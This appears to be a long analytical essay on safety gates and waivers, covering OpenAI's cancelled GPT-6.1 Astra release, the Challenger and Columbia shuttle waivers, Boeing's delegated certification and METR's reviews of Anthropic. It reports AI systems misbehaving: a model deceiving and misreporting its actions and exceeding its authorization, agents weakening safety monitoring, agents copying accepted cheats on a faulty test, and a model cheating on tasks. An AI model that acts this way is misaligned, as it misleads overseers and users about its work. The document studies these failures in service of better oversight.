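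*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the Journal's report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes described its work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its actions to users. A model with both faults is especially worrying because it may act outside its authorization and then hide it.

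Jain's statement gives no scores or pass marks, and the Preparedness Framework is also imprecise here. It lets OpenAI argue that a dangerously capable model is safe by showing "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception, and the approver has to decide what counts as minimal. Such vague wording usually helps a team that wants to proceed, but this time OpenAI read it strictly.

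Jain explained the decision publicly, but the framework again gave the final decision to Altman or someone he had designated. The refusal left OpenAI without an upgrade to its main products just before its developer conference. The setback was limited because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and customers could keep using it. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in its schedule lasted weeks.

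Refusing was also partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. Companies that let an agent change their software do not want it to exceed its instructions and misreport the results. GPT-6.1 Astra was a flawed product as well as a safety risk, so an ordinary quality check might also have stopped it. A model that customers love but that mainly endangers other people would be a harder test. Astra in August was closer to this, and OpenAI released it with restrictions less than four weeks after raising the alarm.

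Public attention was intense by September. Besides the Hugging Face breach, people had learned that an OpenAI agent had gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development. If Altman had then released a model that failed OpenAI's own tests, and the results had leaked, he would have looked like a hypocrite.

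Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. This is a good objection even for readers who trust OpenAI's current managers, because those managers chose freely, and they or their successors could choose the opposite for the next model.

On the day the news broke, OpenAI also proposed an earlier gate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A gate during training makes sense after July, when OpenAI's agents did their damage in a test and no release decision could have prevented it. But the post described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and a company that runs this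 gate itself will face the same pressures earlier.

### The people who supply the bad news

A chief executive can refuse to release a model only if someone gives them a reason to. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did much of the work of finding such reasons. It assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach.

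An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, which also said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate subjects. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

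The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team, but the gate depends more on whether someone still combines the findings and can take them to the Safety Advisory Group. A model just below the threshold in two areas might be more dangerous than either specialist realises, for instance if it can both hack and work unsupervised for days. With all the leaders reporting to Jain, one senior person can see all the findings and has enough standing to press for a refusal. But both the combined assessment and any push for a refusal then depend on that person's judgement and independence.

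The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra two months later is some evidence that the new arrangement could still produce unfavorable findings. It is weak evidence about the Preparedness team's work, though, because the model failed on its conduct and not on any of the three subjects. Constantin also mentions that OpenAI was streamlining before a planned public share sale, which gives managers another reason to avoid long delays.

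By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was well placed to compare what the company knew with what it published, so his criticism deserves weight, though one resignation can't show how most of the safety staff felt. The criticism came days after OpenAI's clearest refusal to release a model, but a company can make a good decision about one model while its staff have sound reasons to distrust how it decides about others.

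The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has called on OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Suppose the group objected to eight out of ten unsafe models, and the leadership overrode two of those objections. The gate would stop six of the ten models, and giving the group a veto would raise this to eight. A veto would not stop the two models the group missed, or a model that never reached the group.

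The framework is about harms such as thousands of deaths, so a few unnecessary delays are worth accepting to prevent them. OpenAI might object that people with a veto but no responsibility for the business will refuse too many releases, because nobody blames them for the benefits lost when a model is held back. That is a reasonable worry about ordinary products, where the possible harms are smaller.

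The more serious problem is that the leadership appoints the group. Even if it lost the power to overrule the members, it could replace them when their one-year terms ended. The veto would work better if the board's Safety and Security Committee appointed the members for longer terms. A smaller change would be for OpenAI to keep the override but require the chief executive to give the committee written reasons before the release, so that the directors could intervene in time.

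### What separates the refusals from the bypasses

In both cases from 2026, staff had tested the model and found something that was hard to ignore. In the earlier episodes, someone skipped the review or misstated its result before there was any finding. A manager who says a model doesn't need a review, or already has approval, can tell themselves that it would have passed. Releasing a model is much harder after the head of safety systems has reported that it deceives people.

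The 2026 findings also reached more people. OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra before it had decided on a release, and after that anyone could ask what had changed. In 2022, the directors had only Altman's word until Toner asked for the documents. A written finding that several people have is harder to misreport than a spoken assurance. This explanation is plausible and suggests an easy precaution of requiring whoever releases a model to see the signed approval first.

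But the two groups differ in many other ways. By 2026, the models were far more dangerous, California had passed a law on safety frameworks, OpenAI had a different board, and its agents had just caused two embarrassing incidents. OpenAI also had little to lose by refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Any of these might explain why the gate held. Anthropic's pause in November came during the same wave of public concern, so it can't show what a developer does when few people are watching.

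These are only five episodes, all from one company, and Murati's doesn't fit neatly because the review went ahead. Suppose some factor, such as public attention, was present in exactly two of the five. There are ten ways to choose two episodes from five, so the factor would match the two refusals by chance one time in ten. Anyone who tries ten such explanations should expect about one perfect match even if none of them is true. The two refusals also came within weeks of each other and involved closely related models, so they are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be.

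The episodes that become public are not a fair sample either. Companies have good reason to announce refusals that make them look responsible, while bypasses tend to emerge years later through lawsuits and former directors. If the public heard about every refusal but only one bypass in five, the two clear bypasses at OpenAI would imply a total of about ten. Refusals can also be undercounted, because a team may quietly drop a weak model long before anyone schedules its release.

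These cases show that a self-cleared gate can stop a valuable product and that the same company's gate can fail without anyone overruling it, but not how often either happens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but a slower schedule doesn't show how the approver responds to bad news. OpenAI already has to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions, so it could publish each year how many models the group reviewed, how many it advised against, and how many of those leadership released anyway.

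## Exceptions that become routine

When a chief executive overrules a safety group, other people may notice such a large exception. Most exceptions are much smaller. A project manager can grant one in an afternoon for a fault that looks harmless. If the fault recurs and the manager keeps allowing it, the criterion eventually stops applying, even though it is still written down and nobody decided to change it.

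### From deviation to precedent

Routine exceptions often begin with a sensible decision. Engineers find that something deviates from the criterion, study it, and judge it tolerable this time. They go ahead and nothing bad happens. When the deviation returns, they cite the earlier decision and its good outcome instead of repeating the study. After several rounds they expect the deviation, so nobody examines it unless it gets worse. If it does, they compare it with what they have already accepted rather than with the original criterion.

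The reasoning has two flaws. A good outcome shows only that the deviation did no harm once. People who cite a precedent also tend to remember the first study's conclusion but not its conditions, so they may not notice that those conditions no longer hold.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes reconstructing NASA's decisions from an archive of more than 122,000 pages. She found that before launch after launch, engineers first treated damage to the shuttle's boosters as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk.

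A later chapter by Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the warnings alarmed so few people. A flight without damage often followed one with damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage had causes that looked unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, its regularity made the shuttle seem to behave as predicted.

### Six waivers for the shuttle's boosters

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the loss to a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was a stack of segments. At each joint between them, a rubber primary O-ring had to hold in the hot gas, and a secondary O-ring served as a backup.

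NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. The gas first eroded a ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had flexed under pressure. The joint therefore did not meet a NASA rule requiring a backup for such systems, and headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight.

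In February 1984, gas damaged a ring in each booster. Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and found in a laboratory test that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA relied on that margin of about 5% to accept erosion on the next flight.

The following January, on the coldest launch so far, hot gas got past primary rings in both boosters. Managers cut an 18-page analysis to one page for the top-level review. On that page, they called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the 1984 review. The precedent was a poor guide because it concerned milder damage and NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup ring two years earlier.

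After a flight in April 1985, Thiokol took a nozzle joint apart and found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and the gas had begun to erode the secondary ring. In July, a committee at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and the center's booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, responded by placing a "launch constraint" on the shuttle. Mulloy also had the power to waive the constraint, and he did so for each of the next six flights.

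| Flight | Launch date | Condition of the booster O-rings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat on a nozzle ring |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Erosion in two places on a nozzle ring |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | No damage |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Erosion of a nozzle ring; gas past the primary ring in two segment joints |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion in both nozzles; gas past one primary nozzle ring |
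| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion in a nozzle and a segment joint; gas past one primary nozzle ring |

Under Marshall's written definition, a launch could go ahead if engineers had enough reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on that flight. Mulloy described an easier test to the Presidential Commission, in which the latest damage had to be within NASA's experience and the earlier analysis had to still hold. Under that test, every damaged flight that returned safely made the next one easier to approve.

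Mulloy did have a technical argument. Engineers believed that putty in the nozzle joint had hidden the faulty ring during a leak check, so NASA doubled the air pressure to expose any ring that could not seal. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which was meant to keep hot gas away from the rings. After the change, 88% of flights had erosion or leakage in the nozzle joints. The fix may have made a complete failure to seal less likely, but it also led to more frequent damage of the kind that managers were learning to accept.

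The constraint was also too narrow. It covered the nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in a joint between booster segments, for which NASA had recorded no constraint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the other joints was suspect too. Enforcing the constraint would probably still have kept Challenger on the ground, because NASA could not launch a shuttle without the boosters.

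In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to stop tracking the problem. The commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, why he had proposed this while the company was still looking for a solution. "Because I was asked to do it," he replied. He understood that an engineering director at Marshall wanted old problems off the list. Staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before Challenger's launch.

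Mulloy called that entry an error. He testified that the constraint had still been in force and that he had waived it for Challenger too. The Presidential Commission found no record of a seventh waiver; by then the exception was so routine that it was no longer documented. The commission also found that the senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the first six waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the level above.

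### What 24 safe flights could show

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Each safe return made the next flight seem less risky, though it showed only that NASA had taken a risk and avoided an accident.

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If every flight carried the same risk, the highest loss rate compatible with that record at the 95% confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12% per flight. A fleet with that loss rate would complete 24 flights safely one time in 20. The six flights under waiver added little evidence of safety, since the limit after the first 18 flights was already about 15%.

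*The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) recounts that NASA's managers put the risk of a shuttle crash at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. The chance of surviving the first 24 flights was 79% at Feynman's figure and almost 100% at the managers', so a perfect record hardly helped to decide between them. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000. The claim that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying had the same weakness.

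The damage itself was much more informative. Feynman gave the example of a bridge beam that cracks one-third of the way through under a normal load. The beam should not have cracked at all, so an engineer can't cite the standing bridge as evidence of a safety factor of three. Mulloy had claimed a similar margin for the rings, pointing out that they could lose about two and a half times as much material as any segment joint had lost in flight and still seal.

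The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against it because of the cold. The managers who discussed this looked only at flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern in their temperatures. Challenger launched with its segment joints at 31°F. On earlier flights, hot gas had affected these joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven affected ones only about once in 300 times.

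Thiokol's management overruled its engineers, and NASA went ahead with the launch. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion.

### Mistake or choice

Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began her research, but she changed her mind. She found that a launch constraint at NASA guaranteed an extra review but did not by itself halt flights, and that a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for many other parts of the shuttle because a formal procedure required engineers to classify every risk they could not remove. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had prepared the analyses that justified earlier flights.

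She concluded that people who were following the rules made the mistake that led to the disaster. They worked in an organisation where cost and schedule counted in every decision, and the reviewers above them depended on the project's own analysis. On this view, the remedy is to change the organisation, because replacing the managers would leave the same pressures in place.

Allinson objects that the word "mistake" makes a series of choices sound like an accident. NASA had chosen Thiokol although the company's proposal ranked last of four on design. NASA later cut safety staff and testing, launched over the objections of the engineers who knew the O-rings best, and did not tell the crew about the danger. Allinson adds that managers who had no formal duty to pass on the engineers' objections should have done so anyway.

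This criticism is strongest for the final night, when managers heard a specific warning and could have waited for warmer weather. It is less convincing about the earlier years, when the same engineers had agreed to fly. But Vaughan is too generous about the waivers, because Marshall did not report the constraint upwards as the rules required, and the last waiver left no record. Even if managers otherwise followed the procedure, as she argues, that is hardly reassuring, because people also follow the procedure at a ritual gate.

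### Taking waivers away from the programme

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and engineers had begun to treat this as routine. Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the official investigation, found that NASA's reforms after Challenger had not done enough to prevent this. The new headquarters safety office had no direct authority over safety staff at the space centres, and those staff were funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee.

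The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) proposed an independent authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements "and all waivers to them". According to the board's list of its powers, published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify launch readiness. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in Warwick's report for the aviation news site FlightGlobal.

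The power to decide what counts as an anomaly matters as much as the power to refuse a waiver. Mulloy's constraint had dropped out of Challenger's review because staff had marked the problem as closed, and a closed problem doesn't need a waiver.

NASA first responded by designing a safety centre before the board's report came out, having heard that the board would recommend one. The centre could re-examine recurring problems that engineers had dismissed, but it was not the independent authority the board wanted. Creating that authority was controversial inside NASA, partly because it did not fit insiders' ideas of who should be accountable.

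NASA eventually put the authority in its Chief Engineer's office. SpaceRef reported that the task group assessing NASA's preparations to fly again judged that this met the intent of the recommendation, because it took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control. This was an improvement, although the Chief Engineer still worked for the agency that wanted to fly.

The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss before NASA retired it in 2011. By the same arithmetic as before, that record is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 13% per flight, so it can't show that the new authority worked. A count of the waivers the authority refused, with its reasons, would be better evidence.

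### Bypasses and freezes in software

Software teams grant exceptions far more often than NASA did. A company whose website is down cannot wait for a weekly board meeting, so it needs an emergency route that postpones some of the checks. This need not be reckless, since emergency changes at British financial firms caused incidents slightly less often than the average change. But the emergency route is also the quickest, so a team with a deadline has a reason to describe ordinary work as urgent, and once a manager accepts that description, other teams can cite it.

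Many code-hosting services offer branch protection, a setting that keeps a change out of the main version of a program until tests pass and a reviewer approves it. Administrators can often bypass this setting, which is useful when the testing system breaks. But on a small team, the administrator may also have written the change, and can then waive the gate for their own work.

A disabled test is hard to notice because the system still reports that every remaining test has passed. Developers switch off tests that fail at random and hold up everyone's changes, intending to repair them later. If a team switches off two tests a week and nobody restores them, 104 are off after a year. If each test turns back on automatically after 30 days, only about nine are off at any time.

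An error budget, the number of failures a team has agreed to tolerate over a set period, offers a more deliberate way to handle exceptions. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy from Google, describes a hypothetical service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. Under the policy, a team that exceeds the budget must stop all releases except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its target.

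The policy's main strength is that people agree on the number before they know which release it will delay. The team can still argue about what to count. For instance, it may keep building new features if another team caused the outage or the errors affected no users. Someone also has to decide whether a bug is urgent enough to fix during the freeze. Disputes about the budget go to the chief technology officer, who is outside the team but may also want the new feature.

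In *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) add an exception they call a "silver bullet". It gives product managers a very limited right to release a critical feature during a freeze, for example before a major conference. Each use counts as a failure, and somebody must write a postmortem explaining why it was necessary and how to avoid needing it again.

Hilton and colleagues also warn that if developers keep building features during a freeze, the changes pile up and cause a burst of failures when releases resume, which has happened at Google. They prefer to measure the budget over a rolling period, such as the last 30 days, because if it resets every calendar month, a team that overspends on the 28th may be free to release again within days. Their advice comes from experience, but they give no figures showing that silver bullets stay rare or that services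 with this policy fail less often.

### When AI agents see an accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolates the effect of a precedent in 17 experiments covering about 20,000 AI agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

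When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

Withdrawing the acceptance helped only partly. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed it, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the file did not label the cheat, and 82% if it labelled the cheat as accepted.

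Agents seem to have treated the label as permission, but they also learned from the cheat how to pass a test that legitimate code could not pass. Both effects are likely in other teams too. An engineer who reads about a colleague's exception learns that managers will allow it and which arguments persuaded them.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated.

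No humans took part, so we can't use the 94% figure to estimate how many engineers would copy a colleague. Vaid cites earlier research in which people broke rules more readily after seeing signs that others had, so the effect probably runs in the same direction for engineers. But an engineer can ask why the rule exists, and may lose a job or a reputation by breaking it. The precedents at NASA also built up over four years under budget and schedule pressure, which a short programming task can't reproduce.

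The experiments are more directly relevant to teams that use AI agents to write and check their code. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Keeping exceptions rare

An expiry date forces someone to decide again, but that isn't enough. Each of Mulloy's waivers covered a single flight, so it expired within weeks, and he granted another. Renewal should therefore be harder than the first request. The team could have to present new evidence or go to a different approver, and after a second renewal the work could stop until someone has fixed the fault. Expiry works best when it is automatic, as with a disabled test that switches itself back on and blocks the next release. The case for expiry dates rests on this kind of reasoning rather than on experiments.

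A fixed quota makes a team consider whether it will need the exception more later. If product managers have two silver bullets a year, using one on a minor feature in March leaves them only one for the rest of the year. But they may come to see the quota as an allowance and use up what is left in December. A quota also treats all exceptions alike, so it suits delays and minor faults better than failures that could kill people, for which the right number of exceptions may be zero. The evidence for quotas is the recommendation from Google's engineers.

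Getting an exception should also take the requester some effort. Mulloy's waivers required a presentation at a review that NASA was going to hold anyway, while Thiokol's engineers thought that some of the lasting repairs would take several years. Making the requester write a postmortem reduces that difference in effort a little. If asking takes too much work, though, people may hide the deviation, so only permission to proceed should require the extra work, and reporting a fault should require none. Hilton and colleagues recommend postmortems, but they do not compare teams that write them with teams that don't.

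Of these measures, review by someone else has the strongest evidence, although that evidence is indirect. The Columbia board recommended it after comparing two accidents 17 years apart, and Vaid's audit line reduced copying by 28 percentage points. But most agents still cheated despite the audit line, which suggests that review should happen before other people have seen the exception succeed.

The reviewer also needs independent evidence. NASA had several levels of review above Marshall, and each relied on a shorter summary from the level below. A reviewer who compared the boosters with their original design, instead of with the previous flight, would have had to ask why hot gas was reaching the O-rings at all.

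## Outside reviewers whom the developer chooses or pays

In most industries, the company under review chooses the outside reviewer, pays them and decides whether to use them again. It also usually controls what the reviewer can see. It may be able to edit or stop the published findings, and it may be free to ignore them. These powers can weaken outside review as a remedy for gated teams waiving their own rules.

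### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on letting organizations choose and pay their own reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have needed a private auditor to measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee, and could hire someone else the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

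The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the others, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Engineers also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could check the accuracy of auditors' reports in both groups.

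Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. The auditors had therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that were over the limit, or 88%. Many of their readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from who the auditors were. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a plant from the median to the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity.

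The trial tested all the reforms together, so it can't show how much each contributed. They may well depend on one another. Suppose an auditor earns one unit a year from a plant and expects to keep the work for five more years only if the reports are favorable. An honest bad report then costs the auditor five units. If rechecks expose one false report in five, the penalty must be above 25 units for honesty to be the more profitable choice. With random assignment, an honest bad report costs nothing, so a small penalty is enough. But random assignment without rechecks would give auditors little reason to visit the plant.

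Inspecting plants more often was a poor substitute for better incentives. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a second trial in Gujarat in which the regulator's own staff inspected plants about twice as often, but average emissions barely changed.

AI developers could copy some of these reforms more easily than others. An engineer can recheck a chimney's emissions against a numerical limit in a day, but two competent reviewers can disagree for months about whether a model has hidden goals. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors to match at random, while only a few companies build the most advanced models and few organisations can review them.

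### Boeing staff who act for the regulator

American aviation gives some reviewers much more power than Gujarat's auditors, but less independence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it has too few engineers to check every drawing and test, so it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has examined and approved the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees and decides whether to promote them. Previously, the FAA appointed such engineers itself, and they reported directly to it.

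Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process before its certification in 2017. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS acted on data from a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

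In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

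Those answers are relevant to Ladkin's question of why engineers in this position do not suffer badly from confirmation bias, though engineers can feel pressure without giving in to it. They also don't show that the FAA's own engineers would have caught the fault. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without fully informing the agency of the change, so an FAA engineer would also have been working from incomplete evidence.

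Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each engineer who represents it, and the law forbids managers to interfere with these engineers' work. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress said that Boeing's new reporting lines left fewer opportunities for interference. The panel still saw room for retaliation through salaries and temporary layoffs.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX, for a series of violations. It alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

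Boeing still had its delegated authority in 2026, under a three-year renewal that took effect in June 2025. The FAA had also resumed letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. If FAA inspectors find many more faults in their weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, the agency has a warning that Boeing's checks have weakened.

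### METR's terms in spring 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented outside reviews in AI. Their terms have changed considerably within a year, and they show how much a review depends on details that its readers seldom notice.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages removed from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

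METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but objected to much of the reasoning. It suspected Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial test scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone, and was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers. On one set of long programming tasks, METR had caught the model cheating in more than 10% of its attempts.

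METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic responded six days later with a revised report. METR then dropped two objections that it had rated significant and six minor ones. It wrote up its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic answered. This is better than the usual practice, in which a company fixes a draft privately and the outsider endorses the result. But Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and the arrangement had no provision for withdrawing it if METR disagreed with the conclusion.

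METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review and had a general right to veto publication. METR ended up rewording only one minor point, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR described the veto as a feature of a pilot and wanted future publication checks to cover only redactions.

Even an unused veto can influence a review, because it gives the reviewer a reason to soften parts of the document to avoid having all of it blocked. Two other terms limited this danger by letting METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and tell the public throughout that a review was under way. If no review had then appeared, outsiders would have suspected that it was unfavourable. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the approver treats a withheld test result as a fail for the same reason.

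Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 29 April that year, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for risk reports and to request a review. The company must also brief the Trust regularly. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less reason than its managers to prefer a lenient reviewer. But they are still part of the company's governance, and approving a reviewer whom managers propose gives them less power than choosing one.

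### What METR found in October

METR's next review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) was still done under the old terms, which let Anthropic veto or redact it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes to wording and method but did not alter its conclusions.

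METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR agreed about the risk mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. Limited ability will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

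Examples in the internal report also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the spring, by contrast, METR had judged that the redactions made little difference to the public's understanding of the risk. Each redaction can therefore be reasonable on its own while together they give outsiders too favourable a picture, and only someone who has read both versions can report this.

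A reviewer's agreement that a model is safe is hard to use as a gate when the reviewer doubts the argument for it. Suppose an approver requires 99% confidence that a model is safe and the reviewer's best estimate is 95%. The reviewer can agree that the model is probably safe even though it fails the approver's criterion. Jurkovic and colleagues did not state their finding as a confidence level, and Anthropic's policy sets no numerical threshold. The same problem arose in METR's earlier review of automated research, where METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence, including its staff survey, did not establish this.

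Anthropic's report even includes a review of its misalignment argument by Claude, the company's own model. Claude may catch reasoning errors, but it is far less independent than an outside reviewer is meant to be.

### Employee-like access

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026, five days before METR published that review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team "employee-like access" and said METR would publish its risk assessments. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

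According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

The new access is much better than what METR had for a model released only weeks earlier. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. An outsider in that position can notice inconsistent answers but has little chance of finding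 something that Anthropic has not looked for.

Reviewers with access to internal systems can find such things. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This test resembles the rechecks in Gujarat more than a review of a written argument does, because the tester produced evidence that Anthropic did not have.

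METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major result of the October access, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but the main limitation of the access was that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe.

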